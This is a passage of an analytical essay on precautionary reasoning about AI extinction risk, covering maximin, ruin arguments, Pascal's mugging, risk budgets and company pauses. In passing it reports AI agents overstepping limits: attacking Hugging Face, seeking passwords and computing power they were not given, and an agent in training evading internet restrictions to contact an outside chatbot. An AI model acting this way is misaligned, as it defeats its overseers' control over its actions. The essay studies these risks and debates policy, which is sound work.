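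His main example of ignored warnings is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the seals in a booster rocket to fail. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 missions.

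Price looks to commercial aviation for a better standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that this rate might be a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out our species.

A rate per flight is hard to apply to human extinction, which can happen only once. Airlines make so many flights that regulators can count accidents and notice if the rate rises. An estimate of the risk from AI can only express how confident someone is, given arguments and partial evidence. It can still be reasonable or unreasonable, but no record of past launches could show that a new kind of AI met a limit of 1 in 10 million.

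The stakes are also very different. A flight with 150 people on board and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing them all has an expected death toll of 0.000015. An AI with the same chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 800. To match the flight's expected toll, the AI's risk would have to be about 1 in 530 trillion. It is also unclear what would count as one flight for AI. If companies released 1,000 dangerous systems a year, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000. But AI might do far more good than any flight, and under the expected-loss rule that would justify more risk.

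The aviation figure therefore can't establish how safe AI has to be, but it shows that a 1% or even 0.01% chance of disaster is far more than passengers accept. Being that low is not enough reason to dismiss an estimate.

Taking a risk seriously also requires much less than stopping a technology does, so a lower probability of danger should be enough to justify it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* argues that extreme future risks should be part of the conversation about AI but shouldn't dominate it. Yet it recommends the precautionary principle and concrete steps against risks that haven't materialized. This is compatible with Price's slogan, though the emphasis is different.

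### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The precautionary principle is a family of rules. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. The AI case easily satisfies the mild version, but people can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

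A more demanding rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second option is the maximin choice. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in 10 million and the slap was almost certain, you might well prefer the first.

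Maximin can therefore be a bad rule when people know the odds. In a 2006 paper, Gardiner limited it to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. People care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that people can hardly accept.
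4. The threat is realistic.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers increasingly support a precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes, and it treats Gardiner's paper as seminal.

The AI case clearly meets condition 3, since no outcome is less acceptable than extinction. It probably meets condition 1 as well. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson cites a survey in which he says most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or higher. He describes this as their best guess, not a calculation from data. He thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He rejects the argument that governments should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them, replying that governments already act on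 rough estimates when they deal with pandemics and climate change. He concedes that AI is more uncertain.

Condition 2 is the biggest problem, because AI might cure diseases or end poverty, and most people care a lot about those gains. A safety test that delays a product by a month would give up almost none of them, so it comes close to meeting the condition, while a permanent ban would give up all of them. Whether the AI case meets Gardiner's conditions therefore depends on the precaution as well as the danger.

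Condition 4 is partly met. AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, but they haven't tried to seize control of the world.

Maximin also can't choose between two options whose worst cases are equally bad. Bostrom hoped that superintelligence would help with other existential risks. If people might die out in a pandemic that an AI could have stopped, extinction is the worst case with or without AI.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has developed a more flexible version, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by ruling it out. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Under maximin, we would choose the first. But the second is better if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the extra 5 in the best case would transform people's lives.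 If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much more sensible.

Sunstein also warns that a country could spend everything it has on eliminating one mysterious catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening. He thinks regulators usually know something about the odds, and a range can be enough to justify a decision. If a precaution costs 1% of what is at stake and would cut the risk by 2 to 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile anywhere in that range. If the range is 0.01 to 10 points, the calculation doesn't show whether it is worthwhile. Many proposals for AI have this second kind of range, because people disagree about both how dangerous AI is and what the proposals would achieve.

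*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion. People who can't assign precise probabilities may decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. Better forecasts would weaken the first reason for precaution about AI but not the second. Someone who learned that the risk of extinction was exactly 1% could still refuse a gamble that looked good on average.

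*There is no core to precaution* argues that precaution can't be reduced to a rule. It argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture our intuitions even about his own main examples, and that a collection of practices from navigation does better. A ship's captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and sounds the horn, without calculating which option has the best worst case.

### Risks that nobody can recover from

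Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a very strict rule for a narrow range of risks. They define "ruin" as a total and irreversible loss, such as a gambler losing his last dollar or a species dying out. They argue that nobody should take an action that might cause ruin on a global scale without near-certainty that it is safe. For local damage, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

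They give two main arguments. The first is about repetition. Anyone who takes a small risk of ruin because it is small will have the same reason to take the next one. If each exposure has a probability *p* of ruin, then:

chance of ruin after *n* exposures = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. This matters for AI because a company that decides a new model is safe enough will probably face a similar decision about the next one, though it isn't obvious which decisions belong in the same series. But ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the first exposure carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin will never exceed 1 in 5,000. The argument from repeated risk is therefore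 a good reason to make each generation of AI much safer than the last, but it doesn't prove that nobody should ever take such a risk.

Their second argument is that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by how much people lose and how long the loss lasts, and extinction lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

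If extinction counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it and a 50% chance have the same infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller chance. The loss may also be enormous but finite, since humanity would probably not have lasted forever anyway. Taleb and colleagues reduce the first problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from ordinary variations in nature, which life on Earth has survived for billions of years, but AI has no comparable record.

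They apply their rule to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but they consider its effects mostly local and well studied. Modified plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones, so people may be unable to undo a mistake. By this test, the rule would cover some AI, though not a chess program that can only choose moves. Software can spread around the world in seconds, and a system that gained control of many computers might be impossible to recall.

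Farmers have grown genetically modified crops for three decades without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of reassurance because evidence of ruin would arrive too late to help. They have a point, but it leaves developers with almost no way to earn people's trust in a new technology. Sunstein adds that severe limits on these crops could seriously harm very poor people by depriving them of cheap food.

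Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models calls for more caution, because if the models are unreliable, the outcome could also be much worse than predicted. People who distrust the models sometimes conclude instead that governments should do less about climate change. The argument for caution may be Taleb and colleagues' most useful point for AI, since it also applies to someone who thinks all forecasts about AI are guesswork, including the reassuring ones.

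### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

A stranger stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. He has no weapon, but he says he has magical powers and will kill a quadrillion people in another universe unless you hand it over. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Even so, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives (10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹²), which outweighs the loss of a wallet. If you assign a lower probability, he can threaten more people to keep the expected loss just as high.

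Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Warnings about extinction might work the same way. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, a project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. Anyone could invent such a project and claim it deserved more money than a hospital.

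Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI research, makes a related complaint in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He says that the main argument for AI doom is the "mere logical possibility" of a huge, sudden breakthrough and a suddenly murderous AI. He argues that innovation mostly consists of many small gains, and that developers monitor and test AI agents in great detail. The gains since he wrote may have been small individually, but they have come quickly. The Hugging Face incident also showed that a leading developer could overlook what its agents were doing, though it didn't show that agents are likely to turn murderous.

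One reply to the mugging objection is that people who worry about AI usually don't rely on tiny probabilities. If the risk is 10%, or even the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues consider a minimum, the case for action doesn't depend on quadrillions of future people. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the people alive today. Cutting it by one in a trillion would save only 0.008 of a person, so the mugger's argument fails if we count only people who already exist.

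But even if the risk is large, one new law or one researcher's career might reduce it by only a minuscule, unmeasurable amount. People do take precautions that reduce other risks only slightly. Wearing a seat belt on one journey is very unlikely to save your life, yet nobody calls this a Pascal's mugging, because there is good evidence that seat belts work. The mugger deserves no money because nothing supports the claim, and a safety measure based on pure speculation has the same problem however large the danger is.

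Another reply is to ignore threats that aren't plausible enough. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that this condition has several names. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner asks for realistic outcomes, and Carter and Peterson call it a "de minimis requirement", from the legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles.

A numerical cut-off is hard to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness (2026)* describes this problem in the debate about whether AIs can suffer. A precautionary rule might require people to protect any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient. But if we can't tell whether an AI meets that threshold, we can't tell whether the rule applies. Similarly, a rule that ignores extinction risks below 0.1% is little help to someone whose estimate ranges from 0.001% to 20%.

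A better test might be whether each step towards the catastrophe has some independent support. People have seen training produce unintended goals, and agents seek passwords and computing power that they weren't given. No one has seen anything similar to support the mugger's claim to have power over another universe. The test therefore separates the two arguments, but it can't turn evidence into a probability.

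### Does precaution forbid everything?

A rule against any action that might lead to catastrophe can't help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence, because it forbids both options. Building it might kill everyone, and not building it might mean that people die in a pandemic that it could have prevented.

This objection defeats the strongest versions of the principle. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid it by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes something new, but a government that proposes to ban AI research is also proposing something new. Milder versions can survive the objection if they let people compare the dangers on each side. The evidence might be better for one catastrophe than for the other, or one option might be easier to reverse.

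Delaying superintelligence has the advantage that people can usually still build it if they regret waiting, whereas they can't reconsider if they build it and it kills them. But some effects of delay are irreversible too, including the deaths of people whom the technology would have saved. A long delay might also let a less careful group build it first. Precaution therefore favours delay only if people have some reason to think that waiting would make the eventual result safer.

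### When the warning isn't about a small risk

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence will very probably kill everyone if companies continue on their present course. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that they don't advocate the precautionary principle or overregulation, and that they aren't warning about a fringe risk "just to be on the safe side".

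If disaster is likely, as some argue, even the simplest expected-loss rule is enough to justify action. A person who believes that a bridge will probably collapse doesn't need a special theory of uncertainty to stay off it. Objections to acting on tiny probabilities therefore don't affect this argument, and neither does the claim that strong precautionary rules forbid everything. But the people who make it have to show that disaster is likely, which is much harder than showing that nobody can rule it out.

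Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of an existential threat make the weaker claim that the risk is unclear and therefore can't be discounted. Critics sometimes refute either this claim or the stronger one and assume they have refuted both. A critic who shows that doom is far from certain has answered Yudkowsky and Soares, but someone who thinks the risk is 3% may still have good reason to act.

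### Would it be so bad if AI replaced us?

The expected-loss rule also requires an estimate of the size of the loss. Most people would say that human extinction would be a total loss, but some believe that AI successors could carry on what matters about humanity.

Hanson argues that future AIs will literally be our descendants, not aliens who compete with us. He uses "genes" to mean anything in us that shapes how our descendants behave, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, love, music, law and liberty, and these AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson compares fear of AI to a ban on leaving Earth. Settlers in space might eventually outnumber the people at home and perhaps even kill them, but he thinks it would be a mistake to treat our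 own descendants as enemies before they exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AIs killing everyone and asked whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

Hanson claims that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. *Are AIs really our descendants? (2024)*, a post on a blog about cultural evolution, argues that this claim rests on a basic confusion. The instincts that natural selection gave parents helped them pass on their DNA. A teacher can pass on ideas to a thousand pupils without feeling about those pupils as she does about her own children. And even if Hanson were right about what evolution favours,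 people don't have to want it, just as they can want contraception although evolution doesn't favour it.

Hanson's argument is more persuasive as a claim about value. If AIs loved music and justice and cared about each other, a future full of them might be wonderful. But an AI that can write movingly about love may not love anything. The argument depends on AIs having these values, and training on human culture doesn't guarantee that.

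Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome new kinds of minds and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They object to building it in a rush, because they expect the result to be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. They doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious, or that it would want to fill the universe with happy minds if it were. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone on Earth and the aliens it meets elsewhere, then fills galaxies with complex puppet shows that never repeat and that nobody is there to watch or enjoy.

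They add that a superintelligence would probably not tolerate other ways of living, since most possible minds don't value diversity. This argument has the same weakness as others based on the number of possible minds, but Hanson's optimism also depends on what training will produce, which he can't guarantee either.

Even worthy successors to humanity wouldn't make it acceptable to kill the people alive now, just as parents who hope their children will outlive them don't hope to be murdered by them. Such successors could at most make up for the loss of future generations.

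Uncertainty about whether AI successors would be valuable doesn't change the expected-loss calculation very much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the successors would be as valuable as future people and an 80% chance that they would be worthless. The expected loss of future value is then 80% of what it would be if they were certain to be worthless. To be worthwhile, a precaution that sacrifices 1% of future value must cut the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points (1% ÷ 0.8) instead of 1. The threshold would reach 10 points only for someone who was 90% sure that the successors would be as valuable as future people.

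### Who counts as "us"?

Existential risk is usually defined as a risk to humanity, but people rarely say exactly what humanity includes. Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that the answer depends on what kind of thing each of us is. He compares animalism, the theory that we are biological organisms, with the psychological approach, the theory that we are minds or selves and continue to exist as long as enough of our mental life does.

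On the animalist view, an AI made of silicon can't be one of us. If such AIs replaced all human organisms, we would be extinct, however humanlike the AIs were. Sauchelli raises a difficulty for this view with a case in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains and nervous systems with artificial parts. Animalism implies that the human race would die out in the process, but many people would say that it had survived in new bodies.

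The psychological approach can handle that case, but what it implies about AI depends on what a mind requires. If a mind needs living tissue, an ordinary computer can't have the kind of mind that would make it one of us. If a mind needs only the right organization, whatever it is made of, some AIs could count as members of our group. If only those AIs survived, we might not have gone extinct. Sauchelli suggests that this outcome might not even be a catastrophe if, say, the AIs had tried to save biological humans from an environmental disaster and failed.

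The less an AI's mental life resembles ours, the harder it is to count the AI as one of us on psychological grounds. Someone who expects AIs to have alien minds therefore has less reason than someone who expects humanlike ones to be consoled by the idea that AIs would be our heirs. Being humanlike wouldn't make an AI harmless, though.

Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory, but he doubts that AIs, at least of the current kind, can be some of us. He isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness he thinks characterizes us. He adds that AIs might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do, without belonging to humanity.

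### Is fear of AI a prejudice?

Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and pursue worthless goals. Hanson thinks these expectations are wrong, so he concludes that the extra fear is just favouritism towards our own group.

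Carlsmith replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob, unlike his neighbours, likes to murder people, they aren't bigots for wanting to keep him away from power. The people Hanson criticizes also don't generally dismiss minds for being made of silicon. Yudkowsky, for example, cares about the welfare of any AI that can be happy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AIs would be dangerous.

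Hanson expects AIs to behave much like people because developers will design them for human jobs and laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly. An AI could do a human job without sharing human values, just as many employees do their jobs without sharing their employer's values. Laws might also stop protecting people if AIs held most of the physical power needed to enforce them.

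A comment on Carlsmith's essay defends another part of Hanson's view. Intelligent people could unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might not unite against humans either, and an AI planning a coup would risk exposure every time it told another AI. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs act as one. The Hugging Face agents are some evidence against it, though most were copies of one model and were trying to pass a test, not to defeat humanity.

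Carlsmith finds Hanson more persuasive about future humans. People's values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and Hanson thinks this happened mainly through competition and economic change, not careful reflection. Even without AI, our distant descendants might have values that would horrify us. If we aren't entitled to control their values, it is unclear why we would be entitled to control the values of AIs.

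One answer is that Aristotle, who defended slavery, might have changed his mind if someone had explained to him why it was wrong. If he had prevented its abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't give this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the changes. Carlsmith says that if future values would horrify us even after careful thought, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it, not less. But he is uneasy about this conclusion, and he thinks people who work on alignment should be too.

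Precautions against a dangerous AI might also harm the AI itself. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* describes a dilemma in which treating AI as sentient and treating it as non-sentient both carry risks. People might protect themselves by locking an AI up, retraining it against its wishes or deleting it, but if the AI could suffer, these measures might harm it.

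## What would precaution require in practice?

Anyone who accepts a precautionary principle still has to decide what to apply it to. A developer could apply it to each new model, to everything the company does in a year, or to the whole industry's attempt to build superintelligence. These choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same activity.

### One release or a hundred?

Suppose a rule requires precautions for any action with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. A company plans 100 releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance. No single release triggers the rule, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

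The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem for precautionary principles in general in *Time for caution* (2022). Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies it to AI in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's work on survival stories. She points out that the principle doesn't specify how many choices to consider together. If regulators consider one release, the principle may not even permit caution, because the release adds very little risk and may do a lot of good in medicine or public services. If they consider the whole series, the same principle probably recommends caution, so no verdict holds in both cases.

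The company would find it hard to stop as the total risk approached 1%. In this example, ten releases add up to just under 1%, and the eleventh pushes the total above it. But the eleventh is no more dangerous than the tenth, and nobody knows the risks precisely enough to tell which release would exceed the limit, so the company could always make a case for one more.

Thoma also argues that people tend to ignore past risks. A company whose first ten releases went well may treat the eleventh as a fresh start. That is partly reasonable, since a danger that has passed can't hurt anyone. But the company could reason the same way before each of the remaining 90 releases, which together carry a risk of about 8.6%, so it would do better to judge its plan for all 90.

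A better-worded principle might not help. Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that a rule that allows such trade-offs must either ignore small differences in risk or set a threshold. Either way, the rule can permit a long series of small risks.

Judging each release separately would also let a company split one risky upgrade into ten small updates that each pass. And models can do harm before their release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of an internal research model, so a rule about releases wouldn't have covered them.

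### Limiting the total

The obvious remedy is a risk budget for the whole series. With a total budget of 1%, the company could make about ten releases at 0.1% each, or about 20 if it halved the risk of each one. It would have a reason to keep making its models safer, even when each one already met the threshold. Regulators would still have to decide which companies share the budget and how long it has to last.

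According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that outside assessors hold each leading company to a monthly limit on existential risk, such as 1%. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. If three companies did so and their risks were independent, the total would be about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶). A limit on each company therefore has the same scope problem as a limit on each release.

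Gan, an economist, asks whether a leading laboratory could keep to such a limit without letting a rival overtake it. His model laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. He takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments:

- At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
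- The chance of an irreversible loss of control during those months is 75%.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader can take up to 30 months.

By the end of this period, the monthly risk without further protection would be about 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times (2⁶ = 64). In this scenario, that would take about 17 months even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety. The work could be finished within 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

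Gan examines a plan in which the laboratory first does only safety research and then follows its original development path. The laboratory gives up less than it might seem to, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match its original pace, and can use the rest for other work. In one version of the plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

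These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast, and the model leaves out how a rival might react. But it shows that it may be impossible to meet both a limit on risk and a limit on delay, and that regulators would have to commit to both before knowing whether they could meet them. Even the successful plan leaves an 8% chance of permanently losing control, which is far above what any standard borrowed from aviation would allow.

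### When slowing down helps

Slowing down doesn't automatically make AI safer. Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between the risk of having a system in the world, which grows with time, and the risk of moving to a more powerful one, which arises however slowly people make the move.

Suppose the current model carries a 0.1% risk for each month of use, and moving to its successor carries a 2% risk. If developers take three months to make the move, the total risk is about 2.3%. If they take six, it is about 2.6%. The extra three months are worthwhile only if developers use them to cut the risk of the move to below 1.7%.

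The best argument for slowing down is that it could allow time for work on preventing risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for AI to improve more slowly so that this work can keep up. Gan reports that Amodei thinks a slowdown could allow a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

Amodei also describes the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The previous section assumed, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent every death. On that assumption, a delay benefits people now alive only if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points per year of delay. A six-week delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 points, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5. Someone who puts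 the total risk at 5% and counts only existing people should therefore reject the ten-year delay, even if it would remove the risk completely. If future generations count, a much longer delay could be worthwhile.

The timing of a delay also matters. In work from 2026 that Gan draws on, Bostrom models several phases of development and finds that a later pause can be more valuable than an earlier one, partly because researchers would have more advanced systems to study and to help them. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has generally depended on progress in AI as a whole. For example, researchers could monitor chains of thought only after someone had built models that reason in writing.

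Developers may not recognise when to pause, and a pause that comes too late can't undo a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends limits that leave a margin for error. These would cover both computing power and research into better algorithms, because progress in one can make up for restrictions on the other.

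### What if rivals continue?

If only the most careful developers slow down, less careful ones may build superintelligence first. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first.

Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, argues that competitors would soon follow the first company to build a self-improving model, which might get only a month or two of advantage. If so, companies have less reason to race for permanent dominance. They would still have reason to fear a careless rival, and the column puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones.

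Eli Lifland (2026) replies to Amodei for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

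Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. The leading country might be able to slow down alone and stay ahead if the research takes a year, but if it takes ten, no lead is long enough and only an international agreement would help. The treaty proposal takes the more pessimistic view that even a five-year pause might not be enough. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, and CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that it could be even harder than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

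The need for defence is another reason to continue developing AI, and Pachocki considers it the strongest, though he adds that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". This need is a better argument against switching AI off than against training new models more slowly, since defenders can keep using the models they have. But those models might no longer protect them if an attacker obtained a much stronger model.

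### Should people wait for an accident?

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI research, much as accidents at power stations turned people against nuclear energy. Vredenburgh agrees that reflection probably won't be enough. Politicians have been short-sighted about climate change, and she expects them to look too few years ahead when making decisions about AI for the precautionary principle to support a ban.

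But she doesn't think that people may deploy AI and hope for a useful accident. Suppose a regulator wants a ban, knows that no party has the power to pass one, and deliberately leaves safety rules weak so that an accident will rally support. The regulator would be using the victims merely as a means of protecting everyone else, which many moral theories forbid.

Some of those theories would judge a regulator less harshly if they relaxed the rules only to promote economic growth and didn't intend anyone to be hurt. But then nobody would be planning for the accident, which would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without destroying humanity. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers respect these moral limits, survival will depend largely on luck.

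An accident may also come too late to serve as a warning. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes a catastrophe, and accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it fails. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks began to hold less cash in reserve, but one that ran short could still borrow from another, so these shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. By the time the danger was obvious, the system was fragile.

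AI could make society fragile in a similar way if companies, armies and public services all came to depend on it. Vredenburgh suggests developing something like the stress tests central banks use to find out how a sudden shock would affect a bank. For example, a government could check how long its hospitals and power grid would keep running if they had to switch off their AI systems. It could learn something useful from the answer without knowing the probability of extinction.

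The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the idea that accidents lead to action. It alarmed people inside and outside the industry, and OpenAI delayed some of its training, but it didn't lead to a ban. Nobody died in the attack, so it is weak evidence about how governments would react to a deadly accident.

### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act, even without a new treaty. Precaution began as a principle of environmental law, but they think it now covers any existential risk to humanity, even if the science is uncertain. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to actively protect people as well as refrain from killing them.

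They find existing regulation inadequate. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a way to shut down certain systems safely but doesn't directly address human extinction. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI models more advanced than any yet known.

The weakest part of the argument is the legal status of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope. International courts have been cautious. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general rule of international law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach didn't reverse the burden of proof. A year later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law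 of the Sea was more favourable, and saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. These cases were about food safety and the environment, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to apply it to AI.

Even if the obligation exists, it doesn't specify what states must do. One government could claim to have met it by requiring tests before each release, while another might think it requires a ban on superintelligence. Courts, like everyone else, would have to decide whether to judge one model or the whole series. A treaty could settle that question, but only for the countries that joined.

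Other critics don't think regulators should concentrate on extinction. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and find many bold claims with little support. They want less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how society already depends on AI and the companies that own it. They collected the papers in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover the incidents of 2026. Their advice would also help against accumulative risk, which comes from the same kind of dependence.

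### Appeals to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the best-known early appeal for precaution, an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", as Bareis and colleagues recount, but no pause followed.

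In October 2025 the same organisation published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This is a strict form of precaution because it puts the burden of proof on developers. Neither appeal was a response to a particular accident.

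Appeals in 2026 tended to ask for slower development instead. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, appeared in July, and Pachocki and Amodei published their essays in September. Pachocki relies most directly on the idea that AI thinks unlike humans, but he also cites the Hugging Face incident, so his case isn't based on theory alone. He wants companies' voluntary commitments to become mandatory safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

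### What companies have done

OpenAI's pauses were mainly a response to things its agents had done. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this came after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause was over by early December, when Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, a weekly review of AI news, described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

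Anthropic's record shows how competition can weaken a promise. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This rules out a pause when competitors are close, which may be when caution matters most.

In November, however, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said the company was delaying pretraining proactively, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The delay is therefore closer to precaution than OpenAI's pauses, though neither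 reason for it depends on AI thinking unlike people, since the weights of a humanlike model could also be stolen.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued during Anthropic's delay and will make up for some of the lost time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because an investor document had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

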